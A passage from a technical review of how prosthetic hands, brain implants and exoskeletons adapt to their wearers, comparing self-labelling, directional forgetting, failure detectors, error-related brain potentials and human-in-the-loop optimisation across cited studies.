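| Movements away from it, relabelled | 0.35 | 73% | 21 of 21 |
| Both kinds of movement | 0.40 | 80% | 21 of 21 |

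Self-labelling helped when the classifier started with sparse but roughly correct patterns. After the shift, when people needed help most, it left 16 of the 21 people unable to complete the test. Learning only from successes also failed for a third of them, because someone who can't produce a successful movement gives the software nothing to learn from. Mistakes were more useful for learning at first, and successes became more useful as control improved.

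After the shift, learning from both kinds of movement gave a throughput of 0.61, higher than the 0.50 the same people achieved before they moved the armband. Practice may explain some of this gain, since everyone took the test with the original classifier first. It can't easily explain the gap between the adaptive methods, because the researchers balanced the order in which people tried them. People rated self-labelling the most frustrating, at 70 out of 100, compared with 24 for the combined method.

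After the shift, the self-labelling classifier stopped producing some gestures altogether for most people. As a result, it switched between gestures less often than any other classifier. Infrequent switching would normally count as good stability, so people who monitor such devices could miss this failure.

A game makes the wearer's intent clear because it has one known goal and immediately scores every movement against it. At home, a hand that opens above a table may be releasing a cup or dropping it. People also change their minds, and they move their hands while talking. Campbell and colleagues expect that their method would treat such gestures as rest, so the prosthesis would gradually stop making them. To help identify intent, they suggest radio tags on household objects, cameras, or force sensors that detect a slipping grip, as well as training in a rehabilitation clinic, where the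 task is known. Their game gave perfect information about the goal, and they leave open how accurate the information from a tag or camera would have to be.

### Forgetting old data without losing control

A classifier gives the wearer little warning of drift, because its output stays the same until the signal crosses a boundary. Regression, which turns muscle activity into continuous movement, shows the drift earlier. Hahne, Markovic and Farina (2017), in *User adaptation in Myoelectric Man-Machine Interfaces*, added artificial noise to the muscle signals of ten able-bodied people and one amputee. On recorded data, the noise affected both kinds of controller about equally. When people could see the result and correct it, the noise affected regression significantly less than classification.

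A regression controller can also adapt, which requires setting how quickly it discards old data. The simplest version multiplies the muscle features, x, by a set of weights to get the cursor or hand position. Recursive least squares updates those weights with each new measurement, without storing earlier ones. Its ordinary form multiplies the influence of all past data by a forgetting factor, λ, at every step. With a new measurement every 40 milliseconds, old data lose half their influence in about 5.5 seconds at λ = 0.995, and in 0.4 seconds at λ = 0.93.

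Problems arise when the new data cover only one kind of movement. If the wearer spends several seconds trying to move right, the evidence about up and down movements fades and nothing replaces it. In earlier experiments with this method, some people lost the ability to reach most of the screen.

Yeung, Farina and Vujaklija (2019), in *Directional Forgetting for Stable Co-Adaptation in Myoelectric Control*, tested a method that discards old data only where new data can replace them. Both versions keep a matrix, R, that records how much evidence the controller has about each combination of muscle signals:

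ordinary forgetting: new R = λR + xxᵀ

directional forgetting: new R = R₁ + λR₂ + xxᵀ

R₁ is the part of the old evidence that has no bearing on the new measurement (R₁x = 0), and R₂ is the rest. Suppose two sensors each start with 100 units of evidence, and only the first is active for five seconds. With ordinary forgetting, the evidence for the second falls to 53 at λ = 0.995 and to about 0.01 at λ = 0.93. A small fluctuation in its signal could then change its weight drastically. With directional forgetting, the evidence for the second sensor stays at 100.

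Five able-bodied beginners steered a cursor to 16 targets per run, with ten seconds for each. In adaptation runs, the software began updating the weights if a person had not reached the target after five seconds. The researchers then froze the weights for a test run and restored the original weights before trying the next setting. They tested directional forgetting at four values of λ and ordinary forgetting at 0.995.

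With the original weights and no adaptation, people reached 51% of targets in the first run and 74% in the last, so practice alone helped a lot. Directional forgetting at 0.995 gave the best result, 85%, compared with 80% for ordinary forgetting. The three faster directional settings gave between 63% and 70%, less than the 74% people reached in the last run without adaptation. That comparison is slightly unfair to the faster settings, because people had had the most practice by the last run.

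Nobody lost control of the whole screen, even at λ = 0.93, whereas the earlier work reported such losses with ordinary forgetting at 0.96. Yeung and colleagues didn't test ordinary forgetting at the faster rates, so the claim of greater stability depends partly on a comparison between two studies. The advantage at 0.995 is also uncertain, because it was five percentage points in a test of five people.

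Directional forgetting limits how far a wrong label can spread but doesn't correct it. During adaptation, the software treated every muscle signal as an attempt to reach the target. Yeung and colleagues call this an important flaw, because someone who has failed for five seconds may start trying contractions just to see what they do. The software then learns those test contractions as commands.

### Can the device detect its own failures?

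A prosthesis that can't identify what the wearer intended might still detect that something has gone wrong and prompt the wearer for new training data. *Automated Instability Detection for Interactive Myocontrol of Prosthetic Hands* (Meattini, Nowak and colleagues, 2019) describes a detector built for this purpose. Six experienced users, one of them an amputee, each carried a mug 20 times between a low surface and one about a metre higher. To provoke errors, the researchers trained the hand on one example of each of four actions, recorded while the user sat with an elbow on an armrest.

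Participants pressed a wireless button when the hand did something they hadn't intended. The researchers also reviewed the video frame by frame to compare the hand's movements with what the task required. The button was unreliable because people pressed it late, sometimes by seconds, missed further failures in the meantime, and didn't notice some failures at all. When the button presses didn't match the video, the researchers relied on the video.

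They then trained a classifier to recognise failures from the hand's internal signals. The most useful signal was how often each finger switched between bending and straightening. The balanced error rate, which averages the share of failures missed and the share of normal periods wrongly flagged, was 18.86%.

That is promising for such a simple signal, but the detector would produce many false alarms if failures were rare. Suppose it misses 19% of failures and raises a false alarm in 19% of periods without a failure. If 50 out of 1,000 periods contained a failure, it would catch about 40 of them and raise about 180 false alarms. If each alarm triggered retraining, most retraining would happen when nothing was wrong.

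The mug task made detection easier because the hand needed to close once and open once, so any other finger movement was suspect. Someone squeezing a sponge might set off the same detector. The detector also looks for instability, so it may miss the stable errors that self-labelling can produce. A hand that has thoroughly learned a wrong gesture may not flicker at all, like the steady but useless classifiers in Campbell's experiment.

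Meattini and colleagues want an automatic detector partly because they think a "human oracle", the wearer or experimenter who judges the device, introduces bias. Their button data support part of this view. People are poor at marking when a failure happens if they are also carrying a mug, so a device that learned from the moment of each press would often learn from the wrong data. Gijsberts and colleagues worry that if wearers forget to reward good behaviour, a controller that was working well may slowly deteriorate.

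But every label the detector learned from depends on the researchers' judgement. They wrote the script that defined what each participant intended, and they decided from the video which movements broke it. Video is better than a button for finding when a finger moved, but it can't show what the wearer wanted unless the task specified it in advance. In a kitchen, a wearer who changed their mind would look the same on video as one whose hand had failed.

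The hand's records can therefore show when a failure happened, and the wearer can say what they meant to do. Meattini and colleagues suggest something similar, with the system asking the wearer after a detected failure to repeat the action and say what it was meant to be. But they never ran the detector during live use, and they leave the problem of finding true intentions in everyday life to later work.

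### Asking the wearer fewer questions

Commercial controllers mostly avoid the problem by collecting labelled data, as Coapt's does. Szymaniak, Krasoulis and Nazarpour (2022) report in *Recalibration of myoelectric control with active learning* that Infinite Biomedical Technologies and Ottobock offer similar recalibration. Gijsberts and colleagues proposed short updates that wearers start when control gets worse. In ten able-bodied people over two days, small updates of this kind kept predictions of finger force stable.

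Szymaniak and colleagues tried to get more out of labelled data through active learning, in which the software selects for labelling only the examples likely to improve it most. Their best methods chose signals for which the classifier had low confidence in its top choice or rated the two most likely gestures almost equally. They tested this on recordings from 12 able-bodied people and two with limb loss. After 1,500 label requests, accuracy in the able-bodied group reached about 86%, compared with 82% when the software picked examples at random. For the two people with limb loss, the gain was at most about two percentage points.

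In this study, a program looked up the correct answers, but no one would answer 1,500 questions. After 200 questions, the best method was still about four points ahead of random choice in the able-bodied group. For daily use, Szymaniak and colleagues suggest asking only whether a predicted movement is correct, and holding back uncertain movements until the wearer confirms them.

Active learning prompts the wearer only about cases the classifier is unsure of, so it misses the confident mistakes that do the most harm as pseudo-labels. In the example of the slipped electrode, the classifier was 99.3% confident in its mistake, and the wearer would never have been asked about it. Occasionally asking about a confident guess would take some of the wearer's attention, but it could reveal an error that the software would otherwise keep reinforcing.

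### Pre-trained networks and self-calibration

Newer systems start from a neural network trained on many other people, which should improve the first guesses. The network in *Pre-training, personalization, and self-calibration* identified 69% of gestures correctly in people it had not trained on. One second of labelled data per gesture raised this to 77%. The researchers then used recordings from 28 people over two days to compare two ways of continuing without new labels.

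The first method clustered the new signals and retrained on pseudo-labels, as described earlier, using the one second of labelled data to match each cluster to a gesture. It raised accuracy to 85%. The second method made the spread and correlations of the new data resemble those of the labelled data, while still penalising mistakes on the labelled examples. It reached 87%. A simpler method from the same group, a self-calibrating random forest (a collection of decision trees), reached 88%.

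Odeyemi and Zhang found nearly the opposite for pseudo-labels, which are a network's own confident guesses used as training labels. When their network retrained on them after a change of day, the average score fell slightly, by 0.012, and only two of ten people improved. Only about 67% of the guesses were correct, and retraining reinforced the errors. The best alternative was to rescale the network's internal features to match the averages and spreads from the earlier session. This improved the score for all ten people, by 0.029 on average. One labelled repetition of each gesture, which takes roughly 25 seconds to collect, helped about as much.

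The results for pseudo-labels probably differed partly because of the starting accuracy and the labelled second of data that anchored the clusters. The test conditions also helped the clustering method. People followed prompts, every gesture appeared equally often, and the network calibrated on the first three examples in each block before being tested on the last two. In ordinary use, a hand may rest for an hour and then make the same grip twenty times, which makes the clusters much less even.

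Rescaling has a similar weakness, although it doesn't rely on guesses about individual gestures. *Is User Calibration Still Necessary for Continuous Myoelectric Control?* (Hariri, Englehart and Scheme, 2026) included a controller that kept adjusting its input to a running average of the wearer's signals. In a short recorded test that began with rest, the average came almost entirely from resting muscles, which biased the controller towards "no motion". It scored 60%, while similar controllers without this adjustment scored 71% to 73%.

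In their main experiment, Hariri and colleagues tested whether the device needs to learn from its wearer at all. They trained six controllers on recordings from 306 people and compared them with three calibrated to the individual user. Sixteen able-bodied participants used all nine to steer a cursor, without knowing which was which. On recorded data, the best of the calibrated controllers was far more accurate, at 91% against 73%. In live use, the calibrated controllers reached 67–68% of targets and the others 65–73%, with no significant difference between the two groups. The uncalibrated controllers moved the cursor along straighter paths, even after the researchers adjusted for its speed.

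These results make it risky to assume that the accuracy gains from self-calibration will carry over to a working hand, because all the figures above for self-calibrating networks come from recorded gestures with no feedback. Campbell and colleagues did find that recorded accuracy correlated strongly with live performance when some of their classifiers were barely working, so it may be better for identifying a broken controller than for ranking usable ones.

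A locked network trained on hundreds of people could avoid pseudo-label drift, if it works for people who need a prosthesis. Hariri's participants had intact forearms and wore the armband in the same orientation as the people whose recordings trained the network. Amputation can leave muscles in unusual places, and a prosthetic socket may limit where the sensors can go. *Leveraging convolutional sparse autoencoders for robust movement classification from low-density sEMG* instead uses a few labelled examples to adapt a shared network to each new person. It reports over 92% accuracy from two sensors, but the method has not yet been validated in amputees either.

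## Can brain signals tell a device when it has made a mistake?

Brain implants have the same shortage of correct labels as muscle-controlled hands, and many of their wearers can't make the movement that would show what they meant. To get labels, researchers have tried setting the wearer a known target, working out the target from what the wearer did next, asking the wearer, and looking for the brain's reaction to an error. The brain's reaction would be the most convenient teaching signal, because the wearer would give it without pressing anything, but so far it is the least reliable.

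### Assuming the wearer aimed at the target

Some implant researchers make the same assumption as the Washington cursor study, that the person was always trying to reach the target. Merel, Carlson and colleagues (2015), in *Neuroprosthetic decoder training as imitation learning*, explain how the ReFIT method uses this assumption. A person first moves a cursor with a rough decoder. The software then rotates each recorded velocity to point at the target, and retrains the decoder to produce the rotated velocity from the same brain activity. In effect, the decoder learns to imitate an "oracle", a formula for what the person must have wanted at each moment. Because the oracle labels every moment, the decoder learns faster than it would from a signal that marks only success or failure.

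Willsey, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *A high-performance brain–computer interface for finger decoding and quadcopter game control*, used a version of this method with a 69-year-old man who had a spinal cord injury. Two implanted 96-electrode arrays recorded activity in the hand area of his motor cortex, which he used to move three groups of fingers on a virtual hand. The first decoder was trained on recordings in which he tried to move his fingers in time with an animation. Once he took control, the software used each finger's decoded velocity as a training label, reversing its sign if the finger was moving away from its target. For example, if the target was at 0.8, the finger was at 0.3 and the decoder produced a velocity of −0.2, the label became +0.2.

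In the last four blocks of trials, he reached 76 targets a minute and completed every trial. He also used the fingers to fly a virtual quadcopter, one of his main goals since before he joined the study.

The researchers designed the training task to keep their assumption true, using controls that are absent when a wearer does everyday tasks such as making breakfast. They ended each attempt after five seconds so that the participant wouldn't ease off during a long one. When two finger groups had new targets, the software held the third still so that he could concentrate. In every other trial, it fixed all the fingers on their targets to collect data while he tried to hold still.

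Willsey and colleagues also measured how long a decoder lasted without retraining. On two days they stopped updating it, and the participant used it until he could no longer complete trials reliably, which took 20 minutes on one day and 53 on the other. Retraining restored his control on the first day. The test involved one man doing a demanding task, but a decoder that fails within an hour would be hard to use in daily life.

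### Working out the target afterwards

*Long-term unsupervised recalibration of cursor-based intracortical brain–computer interfaces* (Wilson, Stein and colleagues, 2025) describes software that infers the target from the cursor's path. The researchers first examined 73 sessions recorded from the same man over five years and found two kinds of drift. In one, the average activity at an electrode rises or falls, which constantly pushes the cursor in one direction. After one to two weeks, the median push was about 79% as strong as the man's maximum effort. Software can remove this push fairly easily by updating the averages. In the other kind, the activity at an electrode comes to represent a different direction of movement, and correcting that requires new labels.

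The researchers' method, PRI-T, divides the screen into a grid and treats each square as a possible target. It finds the sequence of targets that best explains the cursor's positions and velocities, using a hidden Markov model, a standard way to infer something unseen from a series of observations. The inferred targets then serve as labels for retraining, and less certain ones can be given less weight. An older method labels only the movements leading up to each click, so it gains no training data while the wearer is reading or hovering over a menu.

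These labels are pseudo-labels too, but they are less likely to reinforce the decoder's mistakes because they include the wearer's corrections. Suppose the target is directly to the right, and drift has turned the cursor's movements 30 degrees anticlockwise. The wearer aims right, sees the cursor going too high, and steers it back to the target. A decoder that learned from its momentary outputs would keep the 30-degree error. PRI-T infers that the wearer was aiming for where the cursor ended up, so retraining reduces the error.

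The wearer must still be able to get there, however. If the wearer always pushes straight at the target and the cursor always moves at an angle θ to that push, the distance to the target shrinks at a rate of

cursor speed × cos θ

At 30 degrees, the cursor approaches at 87% of its speed. At 70 degrees it approaches at 34%, and at 90 degrees or more it never arrives.

Wilson and colleagues compared PRI-T with a method that aligns the overall pattern of new brain activity with an earlier day's, without estimating what the wearer wanted. After 60 days of simulated drift, a simulated user with a fixed decoder needed an average of 9.6 seconds to reach a target. Daily retraining on known targets cut this to 1.54 seconds and daily PRI-T to 1.50, which was not a significant difference. With daily alignment, the user took about twice as long as with either of these, and some sessions were uncontrollable.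 Each alignment added a small error that the method could not later remove.

PRI-T did badly, averaging 7.9 seconds, when the software waited the full 60 days and applied it once. Someone who stopped using an implant for two months would therefore probably need a session with known targets before letting it retrain itself.

The man then used PRI-T to control a real cursor over 28 days, with no retraining on known targets after the first day. PRI-T consistently did better than the alignment method and a fixed decoder that corrected only for shifts in average activity. But his average time per target with the fixed decoder fell from 6.8 seconds on day 14 to 3.6 seconds on day 28, presumably because his brain activity had moved back towards its original pattern. So the most recent saved decoder isn't always the best one to restore.

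For ordinary computer use, the evidence comes only from recordings. Researchers trained decoders on data from a second man, recorded while he used his implant to write emails, browse the web and read e-books, then tested them on recorded tasks with known targets. With more data, their performance came closer to that of a decoder trained on known targets but didn't match it.

A device could also measure drift without inferring any targets. *Measuring instability in chronic human intracortical neural recordings* describes a method called MINDFUL, which estimates from brain activity alone how unstable the signals have become. In two people who used fixed decoders for 142 and 28 days, the estimate correlated with changes in cursor performance at 0.93 and 0.72. A device could use this estimate to decide when to recalibrate, but it would need another source for the new labels.

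### Nearly two years of use at home

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed account of a speech implant learning at home. A 45-year-old man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement, had 256 electrodes in the part of his brain that controls speech. Over nearly two years, he used the system for more than 3,800 hours without researchers present. He communicated 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words a minute and kept a full-time job.

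The speech decoder learned mainly from his own judgement. After each sentence, he could correct the text by looking at buttons on the screen or using the cursor, then rate it as correct, one word wrong, mostly correct or incorrect. The decoder retrained itself in the background on sentences he had confirmed. He rated 53% of sentences as correct straight away, corrected another 13%, and rated 26% as mostly correct. When researchers gave him sentences to say, the newest decoder reached 99.2% word accuracy, though they acknowledge that free conversation was less consistent.

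The retraining had a safeguard that most of the muscle-controlled systems described earlier lacked. The software kept an update only if it improved performance on sentences held back for testing. Each new sentence had a 33% chance of being held back, and the rest went into the training data. Each training batch also mixed the current day's sentences with some from three earlier days, so one unusual day couldn't dominate the training.

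This test can still miss some of the decoder's errors. The software needs the correct text to test a held-back sentence, and during free use that text comes from sentences the wearer has confirmed. If the decoder did badly on a subject he rarely bothered to correct, those sentences would be missing from both the training data and the test. He said he pressed the wrong rating button for less than 1% of sentences, but Card and colleagues couldn't check his ratings independently.

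The cursor decoder did not learn in the background. The man recalibrated it with known targets, which at first took an average of 17 minutes a day. A neural network trained on up to 44 earlier sessions cut this to nine minutes, and he gained control within the first minute on average. The network's weights stayed fixed during use. The daily recalibration only updated the averages of the incoming signals and trained a separate decoder for clicks.

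His brain signals also seem to have been unusually favourable. On three of the four arrays, the pattern of speech-related activity stayed similar across gaps of more than 18 months, while the finger decoder in Willsey's study failed within an hour. The comparison is rough because the studies used different tasks and measures, but one wearer's results may not predict another's.

Wearers can easily confirm text on a screen, because they are already reading it and can fix a sentence before sending it. When a prosthetic hand drops a plate, the plate has fallen before the wearer can correct the movement. A response to mistakes that the brain produces automatically would therefore be especially useful for prostheses.

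### What the brain's error response measures

An error-related potential is a brain response to noticing a mistake. Researchers usually record it with EEG. Many experiments have tested people watching a robot, but a few have tested people wearing a device.

Kueper, Chari and colleagues (2024), in *EEG and EMG dataset for the detection of errors*, recorded brain and muscle signals from people wearing a motorised arm brace into which errors were deliberately introduced. *Detection of tactile-based error-related potentials (ErrPs) in human-robot interaction* describes such an experiment with eight healthy students. As they bent and straightened the arm, the brace occasionally moved the wrong way for a quarter of a second, and they pressed a button when they felt it. *Advancing passive BCIs* used recordings of this kind to detect errors continuously as the signals arrived. Tacca, Nassour and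 colleagues (2022), in *Neuro-cognitive assessment of intentional control methods for a soft elbow exosuit*, used error potentials to identify moments when an inflatable elbow suit did not behave as its wearer expected.

An abrupt error, such as a brief push in the wrong direction, gives the brain a clear moment to react to, but a knee that has gradually become too stiff does not. Rouanne, Costecalde and colleagues (2022), in *Unsupervised adaptation of an ECoG based brain–computer interface*, cite an earlier attempt to detect errors that unfolded gradually during a continuous task, in which the detectors did no better than chance.

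The brain's error response also doesn't show whether the person or the device made the mistake. Kumar, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Error-Related Neural Responses Recorded by Electroencephalography During Post-stroke Rehabilitation Movements*, asked 15 stroke patients to complete an exercise within a set time. When the patients failed, their EEG differed from that recorded during successful attempts in a way that resembled an error potential. If a patient failed because their arm was weak, a rehabilitation device that took this response as a sign of its own error could change a setting that was working well.

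Distraction is another open problem. In *Error-related potentials during multitasking involving sensorimotor control*, Yasuhara and Nambu (2025) had people keep a ball within part of a board while trying to move a cursor by imagining movements. They point out that little is known about how such multitasking affects the detection of error potentials. Walking across a room with a drink combines tasks in a similar way. The wearers most likely to depend on such a detector have also hardly tested it in daily life. All 13 studies reviewed in *Error-related potentials detection to enhance human-robot collaboration* took place in laboratories.

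### A second decoder that judges the first

Rouanne and colleagues looked for a continuous error signal rather than a reaction to single events. Their participant, a 28-year-old man with tetraplegia, had two implants resting on the membrane over his brain, above the areas for movement and touch. In one set of sessions he imagined movements to control the hands and wrists of a virtual exoskeleton, and in another he moved a cursor. While one decoder controlled the movement, a second used the same brain activity to detect whether the movement matched his intention.

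This second decoder was weak, with an area under the curve of 0.57 for the exoskeleton and 0.65 for the cursor. That measure is the probability that a detector will rank a randomly chosen correct moment above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. To get better labels, the researchers used only the second decoder's highest-confidence labels, about 71% of which were correct.

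Knowing that a movement was wrong identifies the right one only when there are two possible movements, and the exoskeleton had four. If the second decoder classified a movement as correct, the software used that movement as the label; otherwise, it used the control decoder's second choice. For the cursor, which could move in any direction, the software discarded the apparent errors and learned only from the apparent successes.

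The resulting labels were right 64.5% of the time for the exoskeleton. For the cursor, 63.3% were within 60 degrees of the correct direction, where chance would give one third. The researchers then trained control decoders from scratch on these labels and compared them with decoders trained on the true labels.

| Source of labels | Exoskeleton: area under the curve | Cursor: match with the ideal direction |
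|---|---|---|
| True intentions | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| Second decoder | 0.74 | 0.12 |
| Second decoder's output, shuffled | 0.52 | 0.00 |

A match score of 1 for the cursor means a perfect direction and 0 means no relation, so even true labels produced a poor cursor decoder. Taking the shuffled result as the baseline, the second decoder provided about 74% of the benefit of true labels for the exoskeleton and 60% for the cursor, which is impressive for labels that were wrong more than a third of the time. But the researchers simulated the learning on recorded data, and the man never used the new decoders.

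The second decoder also needs its own labelled data, and it can drift. Rouanne and colleagues found some evidence that it is stable, since it worked on sessions it hadn't trained on, and they expect it to be easier to retrain than a decoder for complex movements. A wearer would still need some way to discover that the second decoder was out of date.

### Why most error flags can be false

Like the failure detector from the mug experiment, a detector of error potentials would raise mostly false alarms if the device rarely made mistakes. Suppose a hand makes 1,000 movements, 10% of them wrong, and the detector catches 80% of the errors but also flags 20% of the correct movements. It would flag 80 errors and 180 correct movements.

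| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong movements | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Correct movements | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

Only 80 of the 260 flags, or about 31%, mark real errors. Movements without a flag are much safer to learn from because 97% are correct. This supports Rouanne's decision to have the cursor learn only from apparent successes, although Campbell's game showed that learning only from successes can fail when the wearer has almost none.

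The problem gets worse as the device improves. If only 2% of movements were wrong, about 8% of the same detector's flags would be correct. For 80% of its flags to be correct at the original error rate, it would have to wrongly flag only about 2% of correct movements, down from 20%.

If the device uses a detected error only to adjust the movement in progress, a false alarm does less harm, because it may spoil that movement but leaves the decoder unchanged. *Closed-loop error damping in human BCI using pre-error motor cortex activity* reports a test of this approach in people with implants. The detector picked up signs of an error in the motor cortex, apparently before the movement had visibly gone off course, and the system reduced the error without any deliberate action by the person. Success rates improved and the task felt easier, with the largest effect when control was poor to begin with.

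### Using error potentials as a reward

In reinforcement learning, software tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward. Two studies from Korea University in 2025 used error potentials as part of the reward for a simulated robot arm that had to avoid obstacles while moving an object.

Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, first trained a classifier to estimate the probability, p, that an EEG recording contained an error response. The reward at each step was

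total reward = task reward + α × (0.5 − p)

The task reward covered only success and collisions, and α set the weight of the brain feedback. With α at 0.3, a 90% probability of an error lowered the reward by 0.12. The number after each ± is the spread.

| Weight of brain feedback | Success rate | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.22 ± 0.38 | 2.54 ± 9.49 |
| 0.1 | 0.33 ± 0.43 | 2.98 ± 9.91 |
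| 0.2 | 0.30 ± 0.43 | 3.74 ± 15.79 |
| 0.3 | 0.37 ± 0.45 | 2.41 ± 9.03 |
| 0.4 | 0.26 ± 0.42 | 3.40 ± 15.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 ± 0.32 | 1.86 ± 15.17 |

Moderate feedback appears to help and strong feedback to hurt, but results vary more within each feedback weight than between weights. The highest weight had the lowest success rate and the fewest collisions, which Kim and colleagues suggest is because it amplified noise in the brain signals and made the arm overcautious. They think such caution could be useful where risk matters. But a prosthetic arm that avoided collisions by failing to finish its movements would be of little use to its wearer, and the collision results vary too much to establish that the arm was safer.

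The group's earlier study, *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Kim, Shin and Lee, 2025), reached the opposite conclusion about the weight. It tested weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7, and the highest gave the best results. Late in training, the arm's success rate was 0.39 ± 0.39 with brain feedback, compared with zero with only the task reward and 0.54 ± 0.45 with a detailed reward written by hand. The brain feedback was 1 − p, where p is the probability of error, so it was never negative and even a movement with a 90% probability of error earned a small reward. That may be one reason a high weight did less harm, but the training lengths also differed. Neither paper yet gives designers a weight they could treat as safe.

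Both studies replayed EEG recorded from the same 12 people while they watched a different, real robot. Their brains weren't responding to the simulated arm, so the results can't show whether error potentials would identify its mistakes. Nobody wore a device either, so nobody had to balance, feel the arm push against them, or live with the behavior it learned.

### Random noise and bias

Rouanne's results suggest that a device can learn from very noisy labels. This works if the mistakes in the labels are random, because they affect all movements alike and more data averages them out. Suppose a detector catches a share d of errors and flags a share f of correct movements. For a movement that is wrong a share e of the time,

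share flagged = f + e × (d − f)

If d is 80% and f is 20% for every movement, a movement that is wrong 10% of the time gets a flag 26% of the time, and one that is wrong 20% of the time gets a flag 32% of the time. The better movement still gets fewer flags, so the device will eventually find it. But the gap is narrower than it would be with a perfect detector, so the device needs roughly four and a half times as many trials to identify the better movement with the same certainty.

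Bias is different because the detector wrongly flags some movements more often than others. Suppose movement A is correct 90% of the time but feels sudden, so the wearer's brain reacts to 40% of the correct ones as if they were errors. Movement B is correct only 80% of the time but feels smooth, and the detector flags 5% of its correct ones. The detector catches 80% of the real errors in both movements.

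| | Real errors | Correct movements flagged by mistake | Errors caught | Total flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement A | 10% | 36% | 8% | 44% |
| Movement B | 20% | 4% | 16% | 20% |

The three columns on the right are shares of all movements of that kind. A device trained to avoid flags will choose B, even though B goes wrong twice as often as A. More data will only reinforce this error. A weaker bias could also cause it. With the same figures for B, the device would choose B if the detector flagged more than about 13% of A's correct movements.

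Error potentials respond to broken expectations, so they could plausibly flag an improvement as a mistake, although no study has measured this bias in people who depend on a worn device. A wearer used to a slow hand may be startled when it becomes fast and accurate, and the device might then unlearn the improvement before the wearer gets used to it. But the wearer may also have a good reason to dislike sudden movements. In that case, some of the signals reflect preferences, and the device is wrong to treat them as reports of errors.

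Training data can also bias the detector. If most errors in the data involved the left wrist, the detector could learn to flag left-wrist movements instead of errors. In the exoskeleton task, Rouanne and colleagues guarded against this by repeating examples of rare movements until each type of movement was about equally common among the correct and the wrong examples.

An overall accuracy score wouldn't reveal either problem. Researchers would need to measure the false-alarm rate separately for each kind of movement, in trials where they know what the person intended. The arm-brace experiments are a good place to start, because the researchers programmed every error and the wearers made two distinct movements. They could compare how often the detector flags correct bends with how often it flags correct extensions.

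## Can a powered leg or exoskeleton tune itself from the wearer's effort and gait?

A device that assists walking can avoid part of the labelling problem. Its software doesn't have to work out what the wearer meant by each muscle or brain signal if it can measure whether a few minutes of walking took less energy, or whether the knee bent by the right amount. Researchers have built self-tuning devices using each of these measurements. Energy use matters to many wearers, but measuring it is slow and noisy. A device can measure knee motion in a second or two, though somebody has to decide what good motion looks like.

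### Walk, breathe, adjust, repeat

In each round of human-in-the-loop optimisation, the algorithm chooses a value for each of the device's adjustable parameters. For an ankle exoskeleton, these might be how hard it pushes and when in the step the push peaks. The wearer then walks on a treadmill while breathing through a mask, and the software estimates from the breaths how much energy the wearer is using. The algorithm uses this estimate to choose new values, and the wearer walks again.

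Slade, Atkeson and colleagues (2024), in *On human-in-the-loop optimization of human–robot interaction*, recommend the method because it needs no model of the wearer. Existing simulations predict people's responses to a robot poorly, mainly because the nervous system is hard to simulate. Researchers have used the method to tune from 2 to 22 parameters at once.

The estimate takes time because breathing lags behind the muscles. In the model that Kim, Ding and colleagues (2017) used in *Human-in-the-loop Bayesian optimization of wearable device parameters*, each breath moves the reading part of the way towards the true cost:

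new reading = old reading + (seconds since last breath / 42) × (true cost − old reading)

Two minutes after a change of setting, the breath-based reading of the wearer's effort has moved about 94% of the way to its new steady level, but an average over those two minutes would reflect only about two thirds of the change. The software therefore fits a curve to the breath data to estimate the steady level. This takes about two minutes of walking per setting instead of the usual four to six, with some loss of accuracy.

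### Two ways to choose the next setting

An evolution strategy tests settings in batches, called generations. With four parameters, the wearer typically tries eight settings per generation, for two minutes each. The algorithm ranks them, moves the centre of its search towards a weighted average of the best few, and reshapes the spread of the next eight to favour directions that helped. Four generations take 64 minutes of walking.

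Bayesian optimisation uses every reading so far to estimate the wearer's energy use at each untried setting and the uncertainty of that estimate. It then tries the one setting with the largest expected improvement, which is the average amount by which the new result would beat the best so far, counting any worse result as zero. Suppose the lowest energy use so far is 3.00 watts per kilogram of body weight. Setting A has a predicted energy use of 2.95 with a standard deviation of 0.02, and setting B has a predicted energy use of 3.05 with a standard deviation of 0.20. The expected improvement is 0.050 for A and 0.057 for B, so the algorithm tries B, although B will probably use more energy than the best setting so far.

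That is an efficient way to search, but the wearer has to walk with the uncertain settings, and their effects can differ a lot. *Optimizing hip exoskeleton assistance pattern based on machine learning and simulation algorithms* (Mohammadzadeh Gonabadi, Pipinos and colleagues, 2025) used data from ten healthy adults, whose energy use ranged from 35% below to 50% above the level with the motors off.

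Kim and colleagues compared Bayesian optimisation with gradient descent in people who wore no device and matched their steps to a metronome. Bayesian optimisation found a nearly optimal step rate in about 12 minutes, faster than gradient descent. But it treats old measurements as if they were still accurate. Suppose a new wearer uses 4.0 watts per kilogram with setting A. An hour's practice then cuts energy use at every setting by 15%, so A would now take 3.4. The algorithm tries B for the first time and measures 3.6. It ranks B 10% better than A, although A is now about 6% better, and it is unlikely to try A again.

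An evolution strategy ranks each setting only against others from the same generation, so most of the effect of practice cancels out. Earlier readings affect the search only through its centre and spread. *Shortcomings of human-in-the-loop optimization of an ankle-foot prosthesis emulator* (Welker, Voloshina and colleagues, 2021) describes this resistance to bias as an advantage of the evolution strategy. A Bayesian method could give old readings less weight, much as a forgetting factor does in muscle control, but would then lose some of the efficiency that makes it attractive.

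*Multi-Objective Human-in-the-Loop Bayesian Optimization of a Lower-Limb Exoskeleton* (Janwani, Lerner and colleagues, 2026) raises the same concern. Three people each completed 24 three-minute walking trials with a hip exoskeleton. The one with previous experience found strong assistance comfortable and efficient, while the two beginners were most comfortable with little assistance. This may mean the best setting changes as people learn, but it could also reflect individual differences between the three. Janwani and colleagues acknowledge that standard Bayesian optimisation assumes a fixed target and may miss adaptation and fatigue.

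Simulation studies haven't settled which optimisation method is best. Kutulakos and Slade's *Simulating human-in-the-loop optimization of exoskeleton assistance to compare optimization algorithm performance* included a simulated beginner who was still adapting, and later authors cite it as favouring Bayesian optimisation. Mohammadzadeh Gonabadi and colleagues expected Bayesian optimisation to do best on their simulated wearer, but a second method found the lowest predicted metabolic cost and a third searched most efficiently. Their model pooled data from ten people and did not learn during the search, so the study didn't test how well the methods work while a wearer is learning.

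### How much energy tuning has saved

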